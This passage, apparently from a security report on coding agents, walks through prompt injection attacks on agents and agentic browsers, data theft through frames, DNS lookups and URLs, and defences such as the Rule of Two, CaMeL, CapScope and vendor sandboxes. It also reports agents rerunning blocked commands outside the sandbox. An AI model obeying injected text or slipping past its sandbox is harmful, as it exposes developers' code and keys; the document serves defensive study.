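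To test the attack, the researchers built a small agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a hostile page. Within seconds of the agent loading the page, AutoGen Studio opened the calculator on the developer's desktop. The same attack could have started another program, with the same privileges as AutoGen Studio.

The page's script carried out the attack once the agent opened the page, even if the agent did not believe or obey anything written there. Training a model to resist prompt injection therefore helps only if an injection sends the agent to the page. Microsoft says the same about its own prompt injection filter, which can catch the text that lures the agent but does not intercept the script.

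Microsoft's explanation of the origin check, that anything the agent's browser loads inherits the identity of localhost, is not entirely convincing. An automated browser normally reports the site a script came from, just as a person's browser does, so a local service can refuse requests from that site. The argument is stronger for code that the agent writes and runs outside the browser, because that code can report any origin. In both cases, requiring a login protects the service better than checking the origin.

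The maintainers have fixed the flaw. AutoGen Studio now stores the command on the server and accepts only a reference to it, and requests to start MCP servers go through the login check. The flawed feature never reached the published package, so it exposed only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its development code after the feature was added and before it was fixed. AutoJack is therefore evidence of a design mistake that other tools could share, but it is little evidence of how often attackers exploit that mistake.

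Microsoft recommends that developers require authentication for sensitive local services and run the agent's browser under a different user account, or in a container or virtual machine. Blocking localhost entirely would break the checkout task, because the agent's browser has to reach the dev server to test the page. However, the browser does not need direct access to the database or to a debugging tool left running from another project. Inside a container or virtual machine, localhost normally refers to that environment, so the developer's other services are harder to reach.

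### Agents that weaken the separation between websites

Two studies of agentic browsers in 2026 examined how agents can carry data between websites despite the same-origin policy. These browsers have an assistant that reads pages and sometimes clicks and types for the user. They are mostly consumer products, but their agents have tools similar to those of a coding agent.

The first study, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) by the security company Trail of Bits, divides the environment into four zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, the websites where the user has private data, and the wider internet. Trail of Bits looked at which tools move data between these zones, then combined those tools into attacks. It did not name the products because the vendors had declined to coordinate disclosure.

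In one attack, a hostile page contained instructions for the agent to visit another website where the user was signed in. The browser reused the user's cookies, so the site returned the user's private page. The agent then put a detail from that page into a web address and opened it.

In another attack, Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message to an Instagram user, who asked the agent to summarise the page or the latest message. The agent followed the instructions in the message and retrieved contact names or parts of other conversations. Keeping websites apart does not prevent the agent from reading this data, because the malicious message and the private data are on the same site. The same problem can arise on any site that displays text from other users, including GitHub.

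In a third attack, the agent opened a sign-in link and silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. The user might then have entered private information there, thinking the account was their own.

Some of the browsers restricted which addresses the agent could open, but the researchers still sent data out through DNS lookups for made-up names under an approved domain, and through unusual search terms that an attacker could monitor. They concluded that the models' safety training was not a real obstacle in practice.

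In the second study, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared seven agentic browsers by name, testing them in January and February 2026. They built simple websites on which a fictional Alice listed animals she liked, then asked each agent questions that revealed which parts of the sites it could read. Some pages contained a frame, a part of the page that comes from another website, as many advertisements and payment forms do.

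ChatGPT Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet all read frames from other websites. The other three agents, in Brave, Edge and Firefox, did not appear to read frames at all. Firefox's assistant had the least access, since it received only the text of the main page, after the user had clicked a button to summarise it. Edge's assistant, although it did not appear to read frames, freely read several tabs from different sites.

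Reading frames becomes dangerous if the agent can also type. A hostile advertisement could tell the agent to summarise the whole page, including the user's private messages, and enter the summary into a form inside the advertisement. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this kind of theft with Atlas, both from the outer page to the frame and from the frame to the outer page. Atlas and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords displayed as dots.

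The other three agents that read frames could also type into pages, but the researchers did not find an injection that worked on them. The models refused the simple injections, and the researchers did not try to develop sophisticated ones because they wanted to know what an injection could do if it succeeded. They argue that the same-origin policy in such a browser is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

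OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That is a fair criticism of the report as evidence of how likely a theft is, but it does not rebut the finding about what the agent can reach. The University of Washington later said that Perplexity had also declined the report and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded, while Google, Microsoft and Brave had engaged with the researchers. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes one of the browsers in the study, paid for part of the research.

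The absence of injections has since become less reassuring. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity Labs took over the agents in all four of the browsers that read frames, as well as Copilot in Edge. Notebookcheck reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, without the victim clicking anything.

### What still applies to a test browser without accounts

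Some coding agents can now work in the developer's everyday browser. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI launched a Chrome extension that gives Codex access to the live browser, according to AI Central. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, which can act inside services where the user is signed in, has passed seven million downloads. A developer who uses such an extension to test a page takes on most of the risks the two studies describe.

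A separate test browser with no accounts removes many of these risks, because the agent has no signed-in email or bank page to read and no real account to act in. Trail of Bits recommends this kind of isolation, with separate cookies, history and storage. But hostile text can still enter the conversation from a page the agent opens, and the agent can still send data out.

Those two remaining risks matter more for a coding agent than for a shopping assistant. Trail of Bits notes that a conversation with a browser's assistant does not necessarily contain anything sensitive. A coding agent's conversation contains private source code, and perhaps keys, as soon as it starts work. A hostile page can therefore steal valuable data from the agent even if its browser is empty.

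The finding about frames also applies here. On the checkout page, the card form may be a frame from the payment provider, and a chat widget may be a frame from another company. An agent that reads the whole page also reads the widget's text, which could include an instruction to type something into the widget. If the page contains only invented orders and a test card, the widget's owner gains nothing from them, but the source code in the agent's conversation is still at risk.

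The agent has to sign in to reproduce a bug that affects only signed-in customers. If it uses a test account, an attack like the one on Instagram could reach only that account's data on the site. An attacker could still log the user in to the attacker's own account, but this would do little harm as long as the agent enters only test data.

Hostile text can also persist in an agent's memory after the agent leaves a page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas, Gemini and Comet could combine information from different websites across past conversations. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, which it had collected from several pages. A false statement on a hostile page could enter the same memory, even if it contained no instruction. A coding agent that keeps notes between sessions could have this problem even if its browser has no accounts. For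 example, a page could supply a false address for the payment provider's documentation, and the agent might use it a week later.

Using a browser with no logged-in accounts does not protect against the flaws in EMBRACE that exposed the disk or ran programs, or against AutoJack. An attacker can use these flaws to reach SSH keys on the disk and the database on localhost without any cookies. Protecting them requires limiting which files and local services the browser can reach.

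Trail of Bits also proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The agent's software would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the conversation. The agent could make requests freely while the list was empty. When the list held one origin, the agent could contact only that origin. When it held two or more, the agent could make no requests, because nobody could tell which content had influenced it.

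This proposal would have prevented the theft between websites, but it works poorly for coding because it counts each file as a separate origin. An agent that had read two source files could no longer open the checkout page. A company could treat the repository and its dev server as a single origin, which would let the agent test the page without contacting other sites. However, many different people wrote the packages in the repository and the reviews on the page, and the rule would treat all their text as if the company had written it.

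## The case for never combining private code, untrusted content and outbound access

Nobody can guarantee that a language model will ignore hostile text. When a model follows it, the damage depends on what the harness lets the agent do next. Some security researchers therefore argue that no session should combine private data, untrusted content and an outbound path, which together are known as the lethal trifecta. The argument holds even if models are hard to trick, because an attacker can try many times and has to succeed only once.

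Willison directs this argument at companies that sell filters for prompt injection. They tend to advertise that their products catch 95% of attacks, but he writes that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". The makers of AI tools do fix the leaks that researchers report, usually by blocking the route the attack used to send data out. But they can't do this for tools that a developer has combined, such as an issue tracker, a browser and a private repository. Willison concludes that people who mix tools in this way can stay safe only by never combining private code, untrusted content and outbound access.

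*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that the decisive safeguard for coding agents is limiting the authority they still have after hostile text has redirected them.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: (A) it "can process untrustworthy inputs", (B) it "can have access to sensitive systems or private data", and (C) it "can change state or communicate externally".

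Some tasks need all three. Under Meta's rule, if the agent can't start a new session with an empty context window partway through such a task, it may not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or another reliable check must validate them.

Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant with A and B reads the web and has access to the user's details, so a person confirms every booking and the assistant may not open web addresses it constructed itself. A research assistant with A and C can browse freely, but it uses a browser without saved sessions. An internal coding agent with B and C can change production systems, so Meta would filter everything it reads by author.

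The Rule of Two covers some attacks that the lethal trifecta leaves out, because its property C includes changes that send no data to anyone. One example is an attack on a flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773. Copilot asked the developer before running a command but not before editing files in the project folder, and one of those files contained a setting that turned off the approval requests. An attacker could use a comment in a source file to make Copilot change the setting and then run a command. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, analysed the attack and found no leak, since the demonstration only opened a calculator. The attacker had still taken control of the agent. VS Code now asks the developer before its agent edits such settings.

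The rule also has a gap, because it permits A and C together, the pairing Willison objected to. An agent that maintains an open-source library may have no access to secrets and still plant a backdoor that thousands of companies install. Meta could reply that a popular library is a "sensitive system", which would give the agent property B as well. That reading closes the gap, but developers then have to judge what counts as sensitive before applying the rule.

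### Splitting the work between agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build agents, all based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action.

In one of these designs, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything. A hostile calendar entry could change the wording of an email the agent already planned to send, but not make it send a second one. This design works poorly for debugging, because each step depends on what the last test printed.

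The design with the most influence on later work is the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. It uses two models and a piece of ordinary software between them:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text.
2. When the task requires something from an untrusted page, the privileged model asks a quarantined model, which has no tools, to extract it.
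3. The software stores the answer under a name and gives the privileged model only the name.
4. The privileged model puts the name into a tool call, and the software substitutes the real value as the call runs.

The privileged model can also read the answer directly if its format, such as a number, leaves no room for an instruction. *L3M* (2026) describes a strict version for sorting bug reports. A reader without access to project files or the network decides whether a report describes a fault in a particular component, and a program reduces its reply to one of three fixed words. A hostile report that takes over the reader completely can only choose the word, which gives the attacker at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the agent that acts. The protection disappears if that agent also opens the report.

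Passing free text between agents undoes the separation. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads private records and makes payments but never reads email. On its own, this agent obeys the Rule of Two, but if another agent reads the email and passes on some of the text, an instruction hidden in a message can reach the agent that pays. The rule therefore has to apply to the whole team, so that no agent that can act is exposed to both private data and untrusted text, whether directly or through other agents. A browser subagent that reports to the main coding agent in free text breaks this rule.

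### Tracking where each value came from

A quarantined model can't issue commands, but it can return a false answer. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how researchers found this flaw in his own design. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans every step correctly. But when the quarantined model reads the notes, a malicious instruction in them causes it to return the attacker's address, and the assistant sends the document there.

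CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, closes this hole by tracking data. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call. In the example, the address came from the notes, so the interpreter would not treat it as a trusted recipient and could block the email or ask the user.

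CaMeL can permit a tool for one value and refuse it for another, which makes it more precise than a network rule. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send secrets in a plausible message.

Someone has to write and maintain the policies, though, and users who are asked for approval too often learn to say yes. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark that covers things like email and banking. Data is harder to label in coding tasks. An agent's edit may depend on everything it has read, including private files, package code and error messages, so nearly every value would end up labeled both private and untrusted.

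*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a way to check an agent's actions before they run. The agent writes its actions as code, and a compiler rejects any code that could send private data to an unauthorised destination. This removes some of the uncertainty of checking at run time, but the developer still has to decide which data is private and where it may go.

### Taking permissions away after exposure

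A harness can also keep a single agent and restrict what it may do. The simplest version is a fixed rule. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that removes external email and web requests whenever a task's permissions include reading the company database. A more flexible harness removes permissions only after the agent reads something untrusted.

Dongol used a computer proof checker to prove that the flexible version can work whatever the model does. He compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. If the harness revokes every tool an injection might call no later than the first untrusted read, the real agent can't leak anything or take any action that the reference agent couldn't.

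Whether this holds depends on when the harness removes and restores the agent's tools. In one of Dongol's failing designs, the agent reads a hostile email and then a secret before the harness removes any tools, so it can still send the secret. In another, the harness removes tools between the email and the secret, but an injection can still send whatever the agent already had in memory. If a coding agent had read the source code before opening a web page, an injection could send that code in the same way. A third design fails because it restores the tools for the next job while the hostile text is still in the prompt. Starting that job in a fresh session avoids the problem.

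The proof assumes that the agent made its plan before reading any untrusted content, which is rarely true in debugging. It is more useful as evidence about when to revoke permissions than as a guarantee for an ordinary coding agent.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes labels that stay on a session after the permission that led to them ends. An agent that has lost access to a private repository may still have the code in its prompt, so the session keeps its "sensitive" label. In the paper's worked example, a developer asks an agent to summarise issues in a public repository, and one issue contains instructions to collect the developer's private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary access to eight private repositories. The harness then blocks its pull request to the public repository, and does so again after the access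 has ended. The example was a simulation with chosen numbers, so it illustrates the rule but doesn't test it on a real model.

Starting a new session offers limited protection. Parkinson and colleagues note that it achieves nothing if the new session picks up the same labels again. Hostile text can also carry over in the agent's saved memory, as in the attacks that *PerMIT* (2026) describes. The repository also serves as memory for a coding agent. An injection could have the agent write a line into the project's instruction file, and an agent in a later session would start with an empty context window and read that line with no sign of where it came from.

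*SafeHarness* (2026) reduces permissions only after it detects an attack, disabling destructive tools first and then network tools if the alarm level rises. This disrupts legitimate work less than permanent separation would, but an undetected attack can still use every tool. The case for separation is that detection can't be trusted.

### CapScope

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) applies these ideas to coding agents in a system called CapScope. Before the agent opens any file, a model uses the developer's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code turns that prediction into a limit on permissions, which nothing the agent reads later can raise. Subagents receive only some of the main agent's permissions. The harness checks each tool call against the permissions of the agent that made it.

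Suppose the tests print a fake notice telling the agent to replace a signing key in the source code. The subagent that runs the tests can read the notice but has no permission to edit source files. A different subagent has to fix the bug, so it has that permission, but it doesn't need to see the test output.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python projects, each with one bug. They placed a malicious instruction in a readme, an instruction file for agents, a skill file (a reusable prompt for the agent), a source comment or the test output. The instruction was to do something plausible that the repair didn't require, such as running one of the project's own scripts. They compared four permission schemes in 300 runs, using the same team of four agents and the same model, qwen3.5-flash, throughout.

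| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Bug fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 runs | 72 of 75 runs | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The list of forbidden actions made almost no difference, because the attacks used ordinary project operations that nobody would think to forbid. Attacks succeeded far less often when each agent had its own permissions. The model still tried to carry out the malicious instruction in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness stopped it in most of them. All three successful attacks came through the instruction file. Bouras and colleagues explain that injected text can still influence how the main agent describes a subtask, and so which permissions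 the subagent gets.

These results support dividing permissions between agents, though the projects were tiny and the study used only one model. They don't show whether this prevents leaks, because the attacks were all meant to change or run something, not to steal data. Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope does not protect confidentiality, since a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move a secret. The test command also runs the project's own code, which can do whatever the sandbox around it allows.

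### Private code already contains strangers' text

All of these designs depend on someone deciding what counts as untrusted. Meta's internal coding agent can access sensitive systems and data (property B) and change state or communicate externally (property C) because a filter removes text by unknown authors. In a front-end project, that filter would have to remove much of what the agent works with, including the code, readmes and error messages of outside packages.

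CapScope treats the contents of every project file and all command output as untrusted. By that definition, an agent has both private data and untrusted content as soon as it opens its first source file. Giving it a network connection completes the lethal trifecta, even if it never visits a website. A company that thinks it has combined only private code and internet access may therefore have combined all three.

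In the example from Parkinson and colleagues, the contents of private repositories are labeled as sensitive data but not as untrusted input. If they had both labels, an agent that had read the private code could never write to a public repository, even if it hadn't read any issues.

The company could reasonably treat some of its repository as trusted. Anyone can post a public issue in a minute, but putting text into a package the company already uses is harder, because an attacker must compromise the package or get a malicious change accepted. Attackers have still done this often enough. Trusting reviewed files makes separation easier, but separation then only reduces the risk of a leak and can't guarantee against one.

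Property C causes another difficulty, because editing a file changes state. Interpreted strictly, the Rule of Two forbids a coding agent from both reading and editing a partly untrusted private repository without supervision, which would rule out most of what people use coding agents for. A more practical interpretation lets the agent edit a disposable copy and has a person review the changes before they reach the real project. This relies on the reviewer to catch harmful changes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hijacked agent could write a suspicious web request into the code instead of making it directly. It could also add a reference to a malicious package and wait for the developer to install it.

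The page in the browser is easier to divide into trusted and untrusted parts than the repository. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an agent that starts with the whole screen masked and uncovers only the parts that match its rules for trusted content. If it can't build the mask after three retries, it stops. On the checkout page, the mask could hide product reviews and delivery notes but leave the form and its buttons visible, so the agent could still check whether a double click creates two orders. But the mask would make it harder to diagnose a bug caused by a customer's text, such as a very long name that breaks the layout, and it wouldn't protect against untrusted content in packages.

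### The cost of separation

Critics of strict separation can cite its own supporters on how it makes agents less useful. The safest coding agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues could design never reads outside code or documentation. Instead, a quarantined model converts everything into a formal description of the available functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. The agent loses the explanations and examples, which are often the reason for opening the documentation. Dongol's proofs have a similar drawback, because an agent that loses its payment tool when it reads a bill can't pay the bill. Meta concedes that some sought-after uses will not fit its rule easily, such as background work where asking a person would be disruptive. If a protected agent is too frustrating, developers will go back to an unprotected one.

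Supporters can answer that an agent seldom needs every tool at every step. Dongol shows that a harness can block payments to anyone who isn't on a list of known billers, rather than all payments, and still let the legitimate bill through. An injection could still make the agent pay a listed biller twice. A coding agent could similarly be allowed to push only to one private repository. In the CapScope test, the protected agents fixed only four fewer bugs than the unrestricted ones. They took more than twice as long on average, but they spent part of that time repeating malicious actions that the harness had already refused.

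Most of the checkout task also needs no internet access. The exception is looking up the payment provider's documentation, which Meta's rule allows through a one-way switch. The agent starts with web access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens the code. Any hostile text from the web is still in its prompt, but the agent can no longer send the code out.

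The switch works only if the developer knows in advance what the agent will have to look up. In debugging, the agent often has to read the code to find that out. A separate session without the code could look up the answer, but the question can reveal private information, and the answer brings untrusted text back. The harness would have to restrict the question to something like a package name and an error number, and the answer to a similarly narrow form. For some bugs, a person would still have to read the web pages.

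This reply is convincing about outbound access but much less so about untrusted content. A front-end team can't fix its site without running other people's packages and reading their output, and the agent can't fix the code without seeing it. For the checkout bug, outbound access is the only one of the three the company can realistically remove.

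## The case for containing the agent with sandboxes and network limits

A company that can't keep strangers' text out of a coding session can still limit what the session can reach. Advocates of containment assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model, so they try to ensure that a fooled agent can reach few secrets and has nowhere useful to send them. The agent can still use private code, packages and error messages. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the limits, so text on a web page can't change them.

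The main advantage of a sandbox is that it doesn't have to recognise an attack. A filter has to tell a malicious readme from an ordinary one, but a network limit blocks any connection to an unknown server, whatever its purpose. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, divides the risks from agents into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. A key that never enters the sandbox is safe from all three. The same limits apply to a hostile package that tries to steal data during an ordinary test run.

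Containment also saves developers work. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in internal use. This helps because people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Developers are also more likely to leave a protection on if it makes their work easier.

### Why file limits and network limits need each other

Suppose the agent fixing the checkout bug has strict file limits but an open network connection. It can't read the SSH keys in the developer's home folder, but a hostile product review could make it upload the source code to any server. File limits can't prevent this because the agent has to read the code to fix the bug.

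If the network is restricted but the agent can write anywhere, a prompt injection could have it add a line to the shell's startup file. The next time the developer opened a terminal, that line would run outside the sandbox, where the network limit doesn't apply, and upload the code. Claude Code lets developers turn off its sandbox's file restrictions, and Anthropic warns them about this kind of escape.

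Some openings weaken both limits. Programs on the same machine can communicate through Unix sockets, which look like files. Docker, which runs software in containers, receives instructions through one. A sandboxed command that can reach Docker's socket effectively has access to the whole machine, even if it never contacts the internet.

### How Claude Code's sandbox works

Claude Code relies on sandboxing tools that existed before coding agents. On macOS it uses Seatbelt, which is part of the operating system. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the machine's files and network. On Windows, the sandbox runs only inside the Linux environment that Windows offers.

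The limits apply to each shell command and to every process it starts. This is essential for front-end work because any package in a test run may start other programs. The Miasma malware, which replaced a project's test command, would still have run in this sandbox, but it could have changed only the project and a few other folders and contacted only approved servers.

By default, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. Even in those folders, the sandbox protects the files from which Claude Code loads settings and code, as well as git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically.

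The default limits on reading are much looser. Anthropic says that sandboxed commands can read almost the entire computer, including credential files, and that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to block. Until the developer adds one, only the network limit stops a malicious package from sending out an SSH key. Developers can list the files to block or turn on a setting that hides their personal folders outside the project.

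On Linux, the command runs in a separate network namespace, which has no connection to the machine's real network. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks the command's direct connections. In both cases the command has to go through a proxy, a program that forwards network requests, which Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. A connection then takes these steps:

1. The command asks the proxy to connect to a host, such as the npm package registry.
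2. The proxy looks for the host's name on the allowlist, which starts empty.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its address and connects, unless the address leads back to the developer's own machine.
4. If the name is missing, the developer or an automatic reviewer decides, depending on the permission mode. In the mode that bypasses permission prompts, the proxy lets the connection through.

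A developer or administrator can make the allowlist strict, so that the proxy refuses every unlisted host in every mode.

Because the proxy runs outside the sandbox, a hostile command can't directly rewrite the proxy's rules. This setup should also block the DNS leak that Rehberger demonstrated in 2025, because a sandboxed command can't send ordinary DNS queries itself, and the proxy looks up a name only after confirming that it is on the allowlist. However, the proxy can normally read only the host's name, not the encrypted contents of the connection, so data can still leave through an approved site.

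### What the shell sandbox leaves out

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The tools for reading files, editing files and loading web pages run outside it, under separate permission rules. MCP servers on the developer's machine also run outside it, with the developer's full access. Anthropic notes that blocking a folder in the sandbox's file settings, such as the SSH folder, doesn't stop the agent's own file-reading tool from reading it.

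If the agent's browser comes from a local MCP server, it runs outside the sandbox, which is a serious gap for front-end work. When hostile text contains instructions to send the source code to an unknown site, the sandbox blocks the shell command, but the agent can still send the code through the browser unless the browser tool's permission rules block it.

The sandbox can also lead developers to run more software outside it. On Linux, localhost inside the sandbox is private to each command, so a browser outside the sandbox can't open a dev server that the agent started inside. The obvious workaround is to start the dev server outside, which gives the site's packages the developer's full access.

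Commands can run outside the sandbox in other ways. If a command fails because of a restriction, the agent may try to rerun it without the sandbox, as Cursor's agent did in the EMBRACE study. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and a company that relies on the sandbox should do so.

Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is "not sufficient for fully unattended runs". It recommends running all of Claude Code, including its MCP servers, inside a container or virtual machine. If the browser runs there too, a single network limit can cover it along with the test runner and the page-reading tool.

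The outer boundary comes in several strengths. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel. gVisor handles most of a container's kernel requests instead of passing them to the host's kernel. In Anthropic's comparison, gVisor barely slows pure computation, but it can make work that constantly opens and closes files 10 to 200 times slower. Front-end projects could slow down noticeably because they have thousands of small package files. None of the leaks described so far needed a kernel flaw, so most companies would gain more by bringing the browser inside the boundary than by choosing the strongest boundary.

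### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Blocking the agent's access to a key protects the key, but the agent may need to do things that require it, such as pushing a branch to GitHub. A separate service can hold the key instead. The agent sends its request without the key, and a proxy outside the agent's environment checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request. The agent receives the reply without ever having access to the key.

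Claude Code's cloud version runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers and keeps the developer's real GitHub token outside it. Git inside the virtual machine uses a limited credential, which Anthropic's proxy checks and exchanges for the real token. Developers can store other keys as "network secrets", which a proxy adds to requests for chosen hosts after the requests leave the virtual machine. The sandbox on a developer's own computer can do something similar by giving commands a placeholder, which its proxy replaces with the real key in outgoing requests. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, which it doesn't do by default.

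These arrangements prevent the theft of a key, but a hijacked agent can still do whatever the key allows during the session. In 2025, Anthropic said its git proxy checked that the agent pushed only to the configured branch. Anthropic's current documentation states that the proxy doesn't limit which branches a push can update, and it refers companies to GitHub's branch protection. Without that protection, a hijacked agent may be able to push straight to a company's main branch.

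According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's cloud version gives secrets to the setup scripts and removes them before the agent starts. This works for a password to a private package registry, but not for a payment test key that the tests need.

Cursor's *Secrets & Network* describes a weaker method for Cursor's cloud agents. Cursor removes "runtime secrets" from the tool output and transcripts that the model sees, but the secrets remain in environment variables, where any package in the test run can read them. Filtering the output may also fail, since Rehberger got a token past OpenHands's filter by encoding it.

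### What Anthropic learned from its own products

Anthropic describes different containment boundaries for three of its products. The chatbot at claude.ai runs code in a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers and cannot access the user's own files. Claude Code relies on its sandbox and on developers who can read shell commands. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge whether a shell command is safe.

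At first, the whole Cowork agent ran inside a virtual machine. No program outside could grant it an exception, whereas in Claude Code a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. But when the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop outside the virtual machine and left only code execution inside.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the virtual machine, because they had been hard to audit there and some needed to talk to other programs on the user's computer. Anthropic says that moving the agent loop out had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs. That reasoning does not apply to the MCP servers, which the virtual machine no longer restricts. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide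 which ones to allow.

The established components, including gVisor and the virtual machine software, proved dependable, but a proxy that Anthropic had built itself let an attacker take files out through an approved Anthropic web address. Anthropic concludes that companies should be wary of custom security components. This is a problem for coding agents, because the proxies that filter their traffic and hold their keys are often custom-built.

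Three reported flaws in Claude Code let code run before the developer had agreed to trust the project, because Claude Code read the project's settings first. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to read those settings only after the developer agrees to trust the project.

Isolation can also hamper defenders. A company's security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to collect logs afterwards instead of watching events live.

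Anthropic has an interest in presenting its products as safe, but its account is more believable because it describes several of the company's own failures. In a commentary with the same title, Willison (2026) praised the account and complained that most sandbox products lack thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how much to trust them.

### Which tools the vendors' limits cover

Codex's cloud version has the strictest default of the three cloud agents compared here. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, setup scripts can use the internet to install packages, but the agent then works offline. A developer can give the agent access to chosen domains, a preset list of about 70 domains for packages and source control, or the whole internet. They can also limit requests to types that normally only fetch data, although the URL of such a request can still carry a secret.

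OpenAI's *Cloud environments* states that all outbound internet traffic from the environment passes through a proxy. That should include traffic from a browser the agent starts there, though OpenAI doesn't mention browsers. It is less clear how MCP servers fit into this setup. In the forum thread *Custom MCP server in Codex Web*, a user reported that they added one during setup but its tools never appeared in the session.

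Codex's web search has its own setting. By default, it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, without fetching the live pages, so a search doesn't send a request to an attacker's site. When OpenAI uses Codex for its own work, access to unfamiliar domains needs approval.

GitHub Copilot's cloud agent accesses the internet through a firewall that is on by default. GitHub's recommended allowlist covers package registries, container registries and certificate authorities. It also includes the sites that supply browsers for Playwright, a browser automation tool the agent can use through an MCP server.

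That firewall applies only to processes the agent starts through its shell tool, not to MCP servers or setup steps. If the agent runs Playwright tests from the shell, the firewall covers the browser because it runs as a child process. Any limit on a browser opened through the Playwright MCP server has to come from that server's own settings. When the firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that made the request, which could alert a reviewer to an attack.

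Cursor's cloud agents have unrestricted internet access by default and run every terminal command without asking. Cursor warns that a prompt injection could make them upload code to a malicious site. Administrators can restrict access to an allowlist, with or without Cursor's default domains. Tech Dev Notes' *Capabilities* (2026), a copy of Cursor's documentation, says each cloud agent has its own virtual machine with a desktop and browser. Network limits on the whole machine would cover that browser, but Cursor doesn't say whether its allowlist applies to the whole machine. In the forum thread *Network team allowlist*, a user complained that the default list blocked an MCP server, which suggests that the limits may cover MCP traffic.

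Cursor's default settings let sandboxed shell commands on the developer's own machine contact a long list of package and programming sites. Cursor's *Run Modes* explains that the sandbox doesn't cover MCP calls or page fetches. In the recommended mode, an automatic reviewer checks these requests unless the developer has already allowed them. Cursor calls its run modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

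The browser in the Cursor editor also runs through an MCP server. According to Cursor's *Browser*, it can visit any site and keeps its cookies between sessions, but each action needs approval by default. Enterprise customers can limit the agent to a list of approved sites, and its browser tools stop working on any other site. However, a link, redirect or script on an approved page can take the browser to an unlisted site, and the request that loads that site could carry data in its URL.

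| Tool | Network access by default | Browser | MCP servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, own machine | Open until the developer turns on the sandbox, then an empty allowlist | Outside the sandbox if a local MCP server runs it | Outside the sandbox |
| Claude Code, cloud | Allowlist of package registries and other developer sites | Not specified, but a proxy carries all the session's internet traffic | Connectors bypass the allowlist |
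| Codex, cloud | Off while the agent works | Not specified, but a proxy carries all internet traffic | Not specified |
| Copilot cloud agent | Recommended allowlist | Outside the firewall if an MCP server runs it | Outside the firewall |
| Cursor, cloud | Unrestricted | Not specified, but it runs in the agent's virtual machine | Not specified, though one user found a server blocked |
| Cursor, own machine | Built-in allowlist for sandboxed commands | Outside the sandbox, needs approval | Outside the sandbox, reviewed or approved |

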